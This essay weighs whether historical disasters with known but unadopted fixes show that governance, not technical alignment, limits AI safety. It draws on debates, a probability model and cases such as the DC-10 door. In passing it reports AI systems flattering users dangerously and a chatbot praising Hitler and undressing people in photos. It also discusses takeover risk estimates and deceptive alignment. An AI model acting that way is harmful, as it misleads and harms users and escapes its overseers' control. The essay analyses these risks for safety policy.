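# Do disasters with known but unadopted fixes show that governance is the bottleneck for AI safety?

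## The argument from past disasters and the two conclusions drawn from it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it is alignment, the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Another part is governance, which covers the laws, regulators, treaties, company rules and working habits that determine which systems people build, how they test them and who is responsible for any damage. Researchers and funders divide their time and money between the two, and they disagree about where additional time or money would do the most good.

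One argument for governance draws on disasters unrelated to AI, some of which the people in charge already had a way to prevent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching below the rockets' designed temperature range raised the risk of failure, but the launch went ahead. An unadopted-fix disaster is one that a known and available measure would probably have prevented if anyone had put it in place.

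A remedy is verified when tests that outsiders can check have shown its effect on the hazard. AI misalignment has no verified remedy so far. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) start from the observation that every alignment technique has failure modes, conditions under which there is a non-negligible chance that it does not provide safety. Researchers have responded with defence in depth, which layers several imperfect safeguards. Failure modes alone would not disqualify a technique. Seatbelts also fail in some crashes, but engineers can say roughly how often and in what sort of crash.

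### The premises

Written out in full, the argument from disasters to AI runs like this:

1. Before some major disasters, people knew of a fix that would probably have worked, and the responsible institutions did not adopt it.
2. The obstacles were money, schedules, politics and organisation. Nothing technical was missing.
3. The companies and governments in charge of AI work under similar pressures, so they too might leave a good safety measure unused.
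4. For AI, the technical methods are already good enough, or will be in time without much more effort.
5. Therefore institutions are the bottleneck for AI.

People who use the argument often leave out the fourth line. Without it, they can still reach the weak conclusion that institutions might fail to adopt a technical alignment solution even if someone found one. The strong conclusion is that governance, rather than technical alignment, is the binding constraint on AI safety, meaning that improving governance would raise the chance of a good outcome most per unit of effort.

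Every case in a collection of unadopted-fix disasters was chosen because a fix was known. Such a collection can show that institutions sometimes neglect a good remedy, but not whether a remedy exists for a new hazard or how hard it would be to find one. Only the strong conclusion needs that information, because it ranks two kinds of work against each other, whereas the weak conclusion begins with "even if".

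### Known hazards and known fixes

Kroll and colleagues supply the broadest historical material. Drawing on safety science, which has studied industrial accidents for decades, they argue that people knew the hazards behind catastrophes such as Bhopal and Fukushima beforehand and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the view that such catastrophes are unforeseeable.

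Kroll and colleagues sort these reasons into recurring patterns. Organisations underrate a risk because knowledge of it is scattered among teams. Incentives reward growth and staying on schedule, and constant time pressure reduces safety margins. Managers discourage bad news. Designers leave hard decisions to operators, who take the blame when things go wrong. Kroll and colleagues find the same patterns in the AI industry, for instance in safety reviews that cannot stop a release and in companies that sideline their own research on harms.

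This is good evidence that AI institutions resemble the ones that failed. It is weaker evidence that a fix was available, because people can know about a hazard without knowing what to do about it. Kroll and colleagues caution against treating accidents as the result of omitted precautions. They point out that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. In such cases, there may have been no single measure to adopt.

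They also reject what they call a "solutionist" framing of AI safety, which treats safety as a problem that better technology could solve once and for all. They think safety takes continual effort, maintenance and repair. They do not dismiss technical work, but they hold that improving a model, including its alignment, cannot establish safety by itself. They also decline to discuss risk from hypothetical future systems, the risk most alignment researchers have in mind. Anyone who cites them for the strong conclusion has to set these views aside, since they would dispute that technique and institutions are separate factors that can be ranked. They do report one finding that helps the advocates of governance. Some organisations keep a strong safety record with unreliable components by closely managing the known weaknesses. If that carries over to AI, institutions can do useful work before any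 remedy is available.

### Casper's question

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist with an appointment in public policy at Harvard, made the case about AI more directly in a March 2025 essay. He thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people whose choices triggered it are very unlikely to have been following what was then considered best safety practice. He bases this on the history of human conflict and engineering disasters.

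His main example is nuclear technology. He says the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved, because reactors reliably produce energy and warheads reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons.

Unlike the engineering disasters, the example of nuclear war supports the claim that alignment is not sufficient for safety. A reactor accident may be a case of a neglected fix, but in a nuclear war the weapons would do exactly what their operators intended, and better engineering of the warheads would not help. Casper also argues for this claim separately. He writes that alignment could suffice only if no catastrophe came from complex effects across society as a whole and if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both, especially once the technology has spread.

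Casper illustrated that spread in a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and account bans. Casper says he has never found evidence that any online community used it consistently for sexual deepfakes. Stable Diffusion was released four months later. It had comparable abilities, was open to anyone and had been trained on data that included a lot of pornography. OpenAI's safeguards then made little difference to how many deepfakes people produced. In this case a measure worked, but only one of the two developers applied it. The harm, however, was misuse by people, with the system doing as they asked.

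Casper therefore concludes that the AI safety community should focus mainly on building government capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, wrote the first comment under Casper's essay. He denied that people in his line of work think alignment is sufficient, and said that practically every such researcher he can think of also talks about governance and competitive races to the bottom. Casper answered that he was judging by what people do, and that many in the field act as though alignment were enough. Byrnes found this close to circular, because people who are counted as part of the community for doing technical work will of course be doing technical work.

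His more important point is that alignment is necessary. He argues that if nobody solves it, the world will eventually have a method for building ever more powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die. More and more people will get hold of the method, and using it will be very profitable.

He then says that avoiding extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would require either that (A) nobody ever builds it, or that both (B) someone comes up with adequate practices for building it safely and (C) the relevant parties follow them. Neither B nor C is enough without the other. He considers each of the three very hard.

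Byrnes illustrates this with high-containment laboratories. Biosafety level 4, or BSL-4, is the strictest standard for work on dangerous pathogens, and BSL-2 is much laxer. He complains that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses under BSL-2 precautions, but says this plainly doesn't make inventing BSL-4 technology a waste of time. He wants one group to invent the technology and make it cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to use it, a third to argue that nobody should do this research at all given its current costs and benefits, and a fourth to work against bioterrorists. All four can work at the same time. Byrnes says Casper's essay has the tone of treating technical and institutional work as zero-sum, which he thinks is obviously wrong.

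The scheme gives governance a somewhat larger role than alignment. Keeping everyone from building superintelligence and getting everyone to follow good practices would both be achievements of governance, whereas technical work appears only in (B). One could infer that governance is needed on every path that avoids extinction, but a factor can be necessary without being the one where extra effort helps most. In the laboratory example, BSL-4 already exists, so the (B) part of the problem is done and Byrnes can treat Wuhan as a failure of adoption.

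Casper agreed that it is good that BSL-4 protocols exist. He said he was mainly addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies.

### The premise that alignment is already good enough

The two disagree, however, about whether safety requires getting better at alignment. Casper replied that he does not think it does, because it is more likely than not that "we're already sufficiently good at it". This is the fourth line of the argument, and his strong conclusion depends on it. If current methods are sufficient when used responsibly, the remaining work is to get everyone to use them and to restrain those who refuse. Otherwise, even the best-governed developer could follow every recommendation and still lose control of its system.

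For support, Casper pointed back to his question about best practice, but the answer to that question doesn't establish the strong conclusion. Byrnes gives nearly the same answer (he thinks the chance "pretty low") while also believing that superintelligence will probably cause human extinction. Both can be true. Suppose that nine in ten developers of a dangerous system are careless, and that present methods would fail for careful and careless developers alike. Nine in ten catastrophes would then start with a careless developer, as Casper expects, but making all those developers careful would prevent none of them. The strong conclusion depends on how often catastrophe would follow when people do apply best practice, and the history of neglected fixes doesn't show that for AI.

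Byrnes told Casper that the position was coherent but belonged in two posts, one arguing that technical alignment is easy and the other that governance is off track. Byrnes would agree about governance but not about alignment, because he expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder.

In the interview with Shapira, Casper defended the premise more fully. He now calls alignment "sufficiently solvable in practice" and cites three incidents from 2025 and early 2026. A version of ChatGPT flattered users to a dangerous degree, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later undressed people in photographs on request. He says researchers understood the faults behind all three well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes caused by ignored best practice or ill intent for every one that a well-meaning developer could not have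 foreseen.

The incidents are fair evidence that AI companies leave known measures unused. They are weaker evidence on whether those measures would hold against the hazard that worries Byrnes. Casper notes that none of the incidents involved deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims, or even an agent carrying out a complex task. In each case, people also noticed the fault and patched it. Shapira saw this as the main point of disagreement, because Casper expects humanity to get retries and Shapira thinks a mistake with superintelligence would be final. Casper agreed that he thinks the world is more forgiving, but insisted that his other claim did not depend on this. He said that even a sudden takeover would more likely start with a reckless actor running an openly available system than with the most responsible company using the best safeguards it has.

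That may well be right about who would be in control first. But it assumes that the responsible company's safeguards work, and Casper's own plans suggest some doubt about that. He spends about half his time on technical safeguards, mainly on making openly available models resist tampering. He said that if the field made such models ten times as resistant over the next few years, the technical problems might be solved well enough for him to leave that work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less reassuring. It estimates that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

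Casper also argues for the strong conclusion on the grounds that progress in alignment can do harm, which does not require alignment to be good enough. His reasoning follows the Jevons paradox from economics, in which a more efficient engine may lead people to burn more coal in total because each journey costs less. If alignment research lowers the risk of each powerful system, or only seems to, companies may build and deploy so many more that the overall risk rises. He would therefore halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. If he is right about the size of the effect, extra effort on such research does more harm than good, and governance is clearly the better use of that effort. But he presents the effect as plausible without measuring it, and past disasters with known fixes provide no evidence for it.

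### Whether capable AI would change the institutions

Another commenter under Casper's essay disputed the comparison with past institutions. The commenter argued that powerful AI that people can control or align would change the whole situation for coordination and institution-building, because being smarter can solve most coordination problems. If people fail to control or align it, humanity would no longer play a part. Either way, today's institutional difficulties would last a few decades at most, and much of what decides the outcome in that period would be technical. Casper suspected that this view depends on normal human institutions losing control to some small regime, which he thinks unlikely. The commenter denied that it does and said that better coordination could come about by honest means.

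If the objection holds, the past behavior of institutions is weaker evidence of how they will behave with AI. Technical work also becomes more valuable, because the help with coordination arrives only if alignment or control succeeds first. But the objection applies only after that point, and institutions much like the present ones will have to decide whether to apply the first adequate alignment method, pay for it and perhaps delay a product for it. AI might help them sooner than the commenter supposes. Forethought expects near-term systems, well short of superintelligence, to make it much easier for groups to find mutually beneficial deals and hold each other to account. That is a forecast about tools, which the companies and governments concerned would also have to adopt.

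## What would make governance the binding constraint

The term "binding constraint" comes from development economics. In the 1990s, advisers gave poor countries long lists of reforms, and some countries that carried out many of them still grew slowly. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that governments have too little administrative capacity and political capital to pursue every reform at once, so they should start with whatever holds growth back most.

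Hausmann and colleagues picture an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or credit markets that work badly. Each distortion opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who do it. Reducing one distortion slightly has a direct effect on welfare, which they write as λ, and indirect effects through all the other distortions. The indirect effects can be harmful, and nobody can work out most of them in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues rank distortions by the direct effect alone. The binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ.

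A very large distortion can have a small λ. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax would do almost nothing for growth if firms had no projects worth borrowing for. For the same reason, evidence that an institution works badly does not show how much would improve if it worked well.

### How economists identify a binding constraint

Hausmann and colleagues compare Brazil with El Salvador. Both countries had low savings and little schooling in the 1990s, and both grew slowly after impressive reforms. Both might seem to have needed to save more and build more schools.

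If savings were the bottleneck, borrowers would be paying high interest rates. They were in Brazil, where the real overnight rate was above 30% in 1998. Brazil's growth also picked up when foreign money became easier to get and fell back when it became scarce. El Salvador, by contrast, had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries in October 2001. When Salvadorans abroad sent much more money home, domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and total investment hardly changed, because there was little use for the extra money. The financial return on an extra year of education was also among the highest in Latin America in Brazil, but below the regional average in El Salvador.

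These comparisons use three signs of a binding constraint: people pay a lot for the scarce factor, growth rises and falls with its supply, and easing other constraints has little effect. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil lacked savings and that El Salvador lacked profitable new activities to invest in.

Brazil also had high taxes, poor infrastructure, insecure property rights and weak courts. Hausmann and colleagues gave none of these priority, because returns on investment were high despite them. A better business climate would have made more people want to invest but would not have supplied the money, so it might mainly have pushed up interest rates. Similarly, the failings of AI companies and their regulators, such as those Kroll and colleagues list, can be real and serious without being what most limits AI safety.

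A binding constraint also differs from a necessary condition. El Salvador needed some savings to grow, but more savings would not have helped. The conditions in Byrnes's reply to Casper are necessary in the same sense.

The three signs are hard to check for in AI. Economists can watch growth from year to year, but nobody has a series of past encounters with superintelligence to study. Repeated observation might work for everyday chatbot faults. If every developer applied the best current methods and the faults continued, the methods would be the problem. Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that even in economics this diagnostic method seldom gives development banks clear priorities, because almost every issue can pass for a major constraint in some context. Both sides of the AI debate could make such a case for their own factor. Writing the problem as a formula shows which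 quantities they must disagree about, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

### A model with only a technical route

Suppose that somebody will certainly build the dangerous system, so that the only way to avoid catastrophe is to make it safe. Researchers then have to find a working remedy, and others have to recognise that it works, before it is too late. The chance of this is the remedy probability, r. Everyone who must apply the remedy also has to do so in time. The chance of that, given a verified remedy, is the adoption probability, a. The chance of success is the product of the two:

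S = r·a

S is zero if either factor is zero. Adding 0.1 to a raises S by 0.1 × r, because wider adoption helps only where a remedy exists. Adding 0.1 to r raises S by 0.1 × a, because a new remedy helps only if people use it. If both improvements are equally hard to make, the binding constraint is whichever is lower, adoption (a) or technique (r).

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability for AI. Suppose a is 0.6. This does not necessarily mean that developers are reckless, because five developers who each had an independent 90% chance of applying the remedy would all apply it only about 59% of the time.

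If r is 0.9, the chance of success is 0.54. Adding 0.1 to a raises it by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to r raises it by 0.06, so effort should go to adoption. If r is 0.2, the chance of success is 0.12. Adding 0.1 to a raises it by only 0.02, while adding 0.1 to r still raises it by 0.06, so technical work helps three times as much.

The institutions are the same in both cases. In the model's terms, disasters with known but unadopted fixes are evidence about a but not about r for a new hazard. Somebody already knew a fix in each of those disasters, so r was in effect 1, S equaled a, and only adoption was left to improve. Governance was therefore the bottleneck for those hazards, but concluding that it is also the bottleneck for AI safety assumes that r is high there too.

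Casper believes that it is, and Byrnes believes that it is not. Even if they agreed about every past disaster and about how AI companies are likely to behave, they would still get different priorities from the formula. Someone who thought r equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2 would expect almost equal gains from the two kinds of work, 0.055 from adoption and 0.06 from technique.

A bleaker reading of the disasters could lower the value of technical work and still leave it ahead of adoption work. Suppose that someone studies them and cuts a from 0.6 to 0.3, with r at 0.2. Adding 0.1 to r is now worth 0.03 instead of 0.06, while adding 0.1 to a is still worth 0.02, because that value depends only on r. Adoption work would be worth more only if a fell below r. A bad enough record of neglect could justify an estimate that low, but a collection of cases chosen because they were failures cannot establish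 how common failure is.

### Adding the possibility of a halt

Governance can also keep people from building the dangerous system in the first place. The halt probability, h, is the chance that nobody builds it at all. If somebody does, which has a chance of 1 − h, safety again depends on finding a remedy and applying it:

S = h + (1 − h)·r·a

Adding 0.1 to h raises S by 0.1 × (1 − r·a). The expression in brackets is the chance that building the system would end badly, so a halt helps most when a safe outcome would otherwise be least likely. With h at 0, r at 0.2 and a at 0.6, the gain is 0.088, more than four times the gain from the same increase in adoption.

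| Gain in S, starting from a = 0.6 and h = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to a (more adoption) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Add 0.1 to r (better remedies) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Add 0.1 to h (more chance of a halt) | 0.046 | 0.088 |

"Governance" therefore covers two kinds of work. Standards, inspections and liability rules that spread a remedy are worth most when a good remedy is likely, while efforts to stop the construction of superintelligence are worth most when one is unlikely. Someone who believes that alignment is far from solved has a strong reason to campaign for a halt but only a weak reason to campaign for adoption. Examples of neglected fixes do little to support a ban on superintelligence, because the case for a ban rests mainly on the fear that no fix may exist.

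*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to whole plans. It lists eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them doesn't hold. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 43% of the time. The post argues for several routes that rely on different conditions, so that one can succeed where another fails. In the formula, r and a multiply because they lie on the same route, while h belongs to a separate one. The post also acknowledges that the number of conditions matters less than the chance that they all hold. A halt that needed only one agreement would still be a poor alternative if that agreement were very unlikely.

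The strong conclusion is easier to support under this model than under the simpler formula. For technical work to come first at equal effort, a must exceed both r and 1 − r·a, which is possible only if a is above roughly 0.62. For example, with a at 0.9 and r at 0.3, adding 0.1 to r gains 0.09, while the same increase gains 0.073 for a halt and 0.03 for adoption. Technical work therefore comes first when the technical problem is hard and institutions are good at adopting solutions. If past disasters showed that a is well below 0.62 for AI, some form of governance would come first whatever the value of r, though at low r it would be the kind that prevents building.

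This result depends on treating a halt as a full success, which leaves out any benefits people would give up by never building the system. It also requires the halt to last, because if a ban collapsed after five years, the outcome would again depend on r and a. And it assumes that raising h by 0.1 is no harder than raising any other variable by 0.1. The disasters give some reason to doubt this, because institutions that would not delay a launch or pay for a known repair may be even less willing to give up a very profitable technology.

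### Unequal costs

Each gain has to be divided by its cost before the options can be compared. In the example with r at 0.2 and a at 0.6, a gain in r is worth three times as much as an equal gain in a, but adoption work would still be the better use of money if it cost less than a third as much per increment. With r at 0.9, technical work would overtake adoption work if it cost less than two-thirds as much. The comparison with a halt is closer, because with r at 0.2, technical work comes out ahead once an increment of h costs about one and a half times as much as an increment of r.

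Ratios of this size are possible. One good regulation might bind every large developer in a country, or years of lobbying might produce nothing. Returns also change as work proceeds, because the first few people to work on a neglected problem often find the easy improvements and later ones achieve less with more effort. Even an advocate who knew r, a and h exactly would therefore have to show that the next grant or researcher would achieve more in governance. A person's skills matter too, since a gifted mathematician might add a lot to r and almost nothing to a.

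### When governance raises the chance of a remedy

The value of r also depends on governments and companies, which largely decide how much time, money and computing power researchers get. Suppose an agreement to slow down leaves a at 0.6 but gives researchers enough time to raise r from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance of success then rises from 0.12 to 0.30. Governance would have produced the improvement, although all of it came through alignment research.

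The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario of this kind, which the group recommends rather than predicts. Decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two countries striking a verified deal against runaway intelligence explosions (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) and spending a cautious decade solving alignment. People still build superintelligence at the end, so in terms of the model the agreement works by raising r and perhaps a, not by halting development.

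Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has put figures on how much such political will might matter. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) sets out plans for worlds with progressively less of it. The plans differ mainly in lead time, meaning how long people can work on safety before they have to go ahead.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would allow ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months over competitors to work on misalignment, then hands over to AI systems quickly and somewhat untidily. In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest in safety, but a small team inside it tries to get useful safety research out of the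 AI systems themselves with limited computing power. Plan E is for a world in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create the missing political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The technical problem is the same under every plan, so his estimates imply that how seriously people take it could change the risk by 68 percentage points. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". It also reports that Stuart Russell, an AI professor, thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

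If Greenblatt is right, r depends heavily on governance, and counting only the effect of governance on adoption would badly understate its value. But his percentages are one researcher's judgement rather than experimental results, and they combine the chance of finding a remedy with the chance that people use it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entrants in a forecasting contest on AI in 2025. Success over a single year is only modest evidence that he can accurately forecast a takeover, which has no precedent.

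Greenblatt's advice is also less favourable to governments than the gap between 7% and 75% might suggest. He concludes that effort should go mainly to Plans C and D, where a company or a small team inside it has to manage without much outside help, and he stresses the importance of the people who work at AI companies and lead them. This is consistent with his estimates, because Plan A could be by far the safest even if an extra year of work did little to bring it about. The binding constraint depends on how much an extra unit of effort would improve our actual prospects, which the 68-point gap between the two scenarios doesn't measure.

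The value of a delay also depends on how quickly r rises with time. A few more months of testing might raise r a lot if researchers already have methods that nearly work, but even a decade might raise it little if they need an idea that nobody has had. Two people could therefore support the same treaty for different reasons, one because it would give alignment researchers time to finish and the other because it might last indefinitely.

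### Effects in the other direction, and over time

Technical work can also change the institutional factors. Byrnes wanted researchers to make high-containment laboratories cheap and easy to use, as well as technically possible. An equivalent for AI would be to reduce the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. A remedy with a small tax meets less resistance, so the researchers who developed it would have made adoption more likely without persuading any regulators.

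The effect can also be harmful. Casper warns that progress in alignment may encourage companies to build more. Suppose that h is 0.1, r is 0.2 and a is 0.6, which gives S = 0.208. An advance in alignment then raises r to 0.3, but it reassures governments so much that they stop considering a halt, and h falls to 0. S is now 0.18, so the advance has made the world slightly less safe. Hausmann and colleagues thought indirect effects like this were too hard to predict, so they advised reformers to look for direct effects large enough to outweigh them. If h had fallen only to 0.05, S would have been 0.221 and the advance would still have been worthwhile.

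The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic, the third country Hausmann and colleagues discuss, had weak institutions and made only modest reforms around 1991, but it grew fast for about a decade on tourism, export factories and money from Dominicans abroad. Weak bank regulation mattered little at first. As the economy expanded, so did the banks, and some became influential enough to block new laws and their regulator's actions. A banking crisis then added more than 20% of national income to the public debt.

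Under the model, the binding constraint could change in a similar way for AI. With a at 0.6 and no prospect of a halt, technical work comes first while r is 0.2, but adoption comes first once r passes 0.6. Even so, the Dominican case suggests that it would be a mistake to put everything into research until a remedy is in sight. The banks were strong enough to deny the regulator its powers by the time it needed them, and AI companies may likewise be harder to regulate after several more years of growth. Building the capacity to enforce a remedy could be worthwhile well before adoption is the binding constraint, provided that the capacity takes years to build and does not depend on knowing exactly what the remedy will be.

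## What was known before four disasters

Official investigations of four disasters allow a check on the assumption that only adoption was missing. Somebody had documented the hazard before each one, in two cases decades earlier. But "the fix was known" can refer to a known hazard (a danger somebody has described), a proposed fix (a measure somebody has suggested against it) or a verified remedy. The cases of the DC-10, the railways, Reagan National Airport and the space shuttle Challenger had reached different stages by the time of the disasters.

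### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 was a wide-bodied airliner with an outward-opening cargo door at the rear. Air pressure inside a climbing aircraft pushes hard on such a door, so the latches have to hold it shut. An electric motor closed the latches. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and closed a small vent door. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins were supposed to jam, the handle would not go down, and the open vent would keep the aircraft from pressurising. The cabin floor above the hold was a second weakness. The control cables ran through its beams, which could not bear full cabin pressure if the hold suddenly lost pressure.

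A DC-10 cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Airlines continued to have trouble closing the door, with more than a hundred complaints by June 1972, according to the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*.

On 12 June 1972, a cargo door on an American Airlines DC-10 came open near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the crew landed in Detroit and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but cannot issue regulations, worked out how the door had failed. In its report, *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), the worker who closed the door recalls forcing the handle with his knee. The manufacturer's test showed that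 about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle without the locking pins engaging. The same force bent a tube inside the door, and this bending could turn off the cockpit warning light.

Within a month the NTSB recommended a lock that would make it physically impossible to stow the handle unless the pins were in place. It also recommended vents between the cabin and hold, so that the floor would survive if a door did open. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were inspecting and modifying the doors, and that complete venting might not be feasible.

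The FAA had also drafted an emergency airworthiness directive, which would have had the force of law, but never issued it. According to the FAA's later account, McDonnell Douglas offered to run its own modification campaign, and the agency accepted. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the ethics of the affair, gives the commercial reason that a public directive would have helped Lockheed, which was competing with McDonnell Douglas for a market that had room for only one of them. The main modification, in McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), was a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. The bulletin listed compliance as "Recommended." The FAA's administrator at the time, John Shaffer, maintained that a bulletin worked as well as a directive. House subcommittee records cited in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* indicate that several aircraft still lacked the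 modification eight months later.

Some engineers thought the modifications themselves were too weak. Dan Applegate headed project engineering at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors. Two weeks after Windsor, he wrote to his managers that more doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years, and that he "would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." Convair never passed the warning on. *DC-10 Case* explains that Convair might have had to pay under its contract for changes it requested so late, while Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew.

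On 3 March 1974, nearly 21 months after Windsor, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the cables broke, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records listed the support plate as installed, but investigators found none on the door. Somebody had also misadjusted the pins and the warning switch. There was a small window for checking the pins, but nobody had looked through it before take-off.

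When people say the DC-10 had a known fix, they usually mean the plate, but it was only a partial fix. The NTSB had asked for a change that would make the error impossible. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), it judged that the 1972 bulletins would substantially reduce the risk but not meet that standard. A redesigned "closed loop" lock did meet it, and McDonnell Douglas published the bulletin for that lock on 25 October 1973, four months before the crash, but airlines were not required to install it.

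The FAA doubts that a directive in 1972 would have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the records wrongly showed the work as done. But when the FAA eventually issued a directive in 1974, it backed it with inspections of the fleet. The Turkish aircraft was with its manufacturer for the second half of 1972, so a similar inspection then could have exposed the missing plate.

The work was not difficult enough to explain the delay. The first compulsory order came within four days of the crash, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) set 1 July 1974 as the deadline for the closed-loop lock. Aviation Week (1974) reported that by April mechanics were installing the lock on the 130 DC-10s in service. The FAA did not review the cargo doors of other aircraft types until 1989, after a door came off a United Airlines Boeing 747 and nine passengers died.

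### Automatic train control and Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. In its final report, adopted in January 2010, the NTSB found that the driver had been texting and had sent his last message about 22 seconds before the collision. It also cited a contributing cause, the lack of positive train control, which would have stopped the train before the signal.

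Positive train control is a computer on the locomotive that tracks the train's position and speed and receives the signals and speed limits ahead. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver has not braked by the last safe moment, the computer applies the brakes.

Drivers missing signals is one of the oldest hazards in railway safety. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 American railroads to install some form of automatic protection against it on part of their passenger lines. After two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that regulators study a requirement for automatic control where passenger trains have to meet other trains. In 1990 the board put the idea on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. From 2000, Amtrak used a modern version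 on parts of the line between Washington and Boston.

By 2008, automatic braking was a verified remedy in the sense that it had worked on railways for decades. But much of the work needed for a national system in America was unfinished. Freight and passenger companies there run trains on each other's tracks, so their equipment had to work together. They also needed radio spectrum, new software and an accurate map of every signal and switch.

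The system was also expensive. The Federal Railroad Administration, which could have required it, repeatedly concluded that the safety benefits alone did not justify the cost. In its 2010 rule, the agency estimated the cost at roughly 10 to 13 billion dollars over 20 years, about twenty times the value of the accidents prevented. One can object to how the agency valued a life or what it left out, but it decided to wait after weighing costs and benefits by its own figures, so it is unfair to say it forgot about a cheap repair.

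The politics changed after Chatsworth. On 16 October 2008, 34 days after the collision, the president signed a law requiring positive train control and giving the railroads until the end of 2015 to comply. They missed the deadline, Congress extended it, and the regulator announced in December 2020 that the system was working on all the lines the law covered. In May 2015, while that work was under way, an Amtrak train derailed at excessive speed in Philadelphia and eight people died. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented that accident too. The legal requirement came 38 years after the board's first recommendation, and carrying it out took another 12.

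### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The probable cause the NTSB adopted a year later begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path (quoted in AIN, *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

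Pilots had complained for decades about how close helicopters flew to the landing path at Reagan Airport. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?* (2025) reprints some of their reports to an FAA safety database. One pilot called the arrangement "an accident waiting to happen" in 1991, and another used the same words in 1993. Helicopters had to stay below 200 feet on this stretch of the river. The Washington Post calculated that this left 15 feet between their route and the landing path at the closest point. The NTSB's early estimate was about 75 feet for a helicopter keeping to the eastern bank, which is still a small gap. The Black Hawk in the crash was above the limit, at about 278 feet.

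The FAA also had data on how often helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the airport. In March 2025 the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticises the FAA for not analysing such data properly and for not acting on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Army had no programme for monitoring the flight data of helicopters near big airports, so it did not notice that its crews routinely flew too high.

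Pilots relied mostly on eyesight to stay clear of other aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis of how that failed. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they twice answered that they could see it and would stay clear. When he told them to pass behind it, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". He was handling up to 12 aircraft because a supervisor had combined the helicopter and airliner positions. Two weeks after the crash, The New Atlantis listed understaffing among the obvious problems. The NTSB agreed that the tower was below its staffing target but found that enough staff were present that night to split the two positions.

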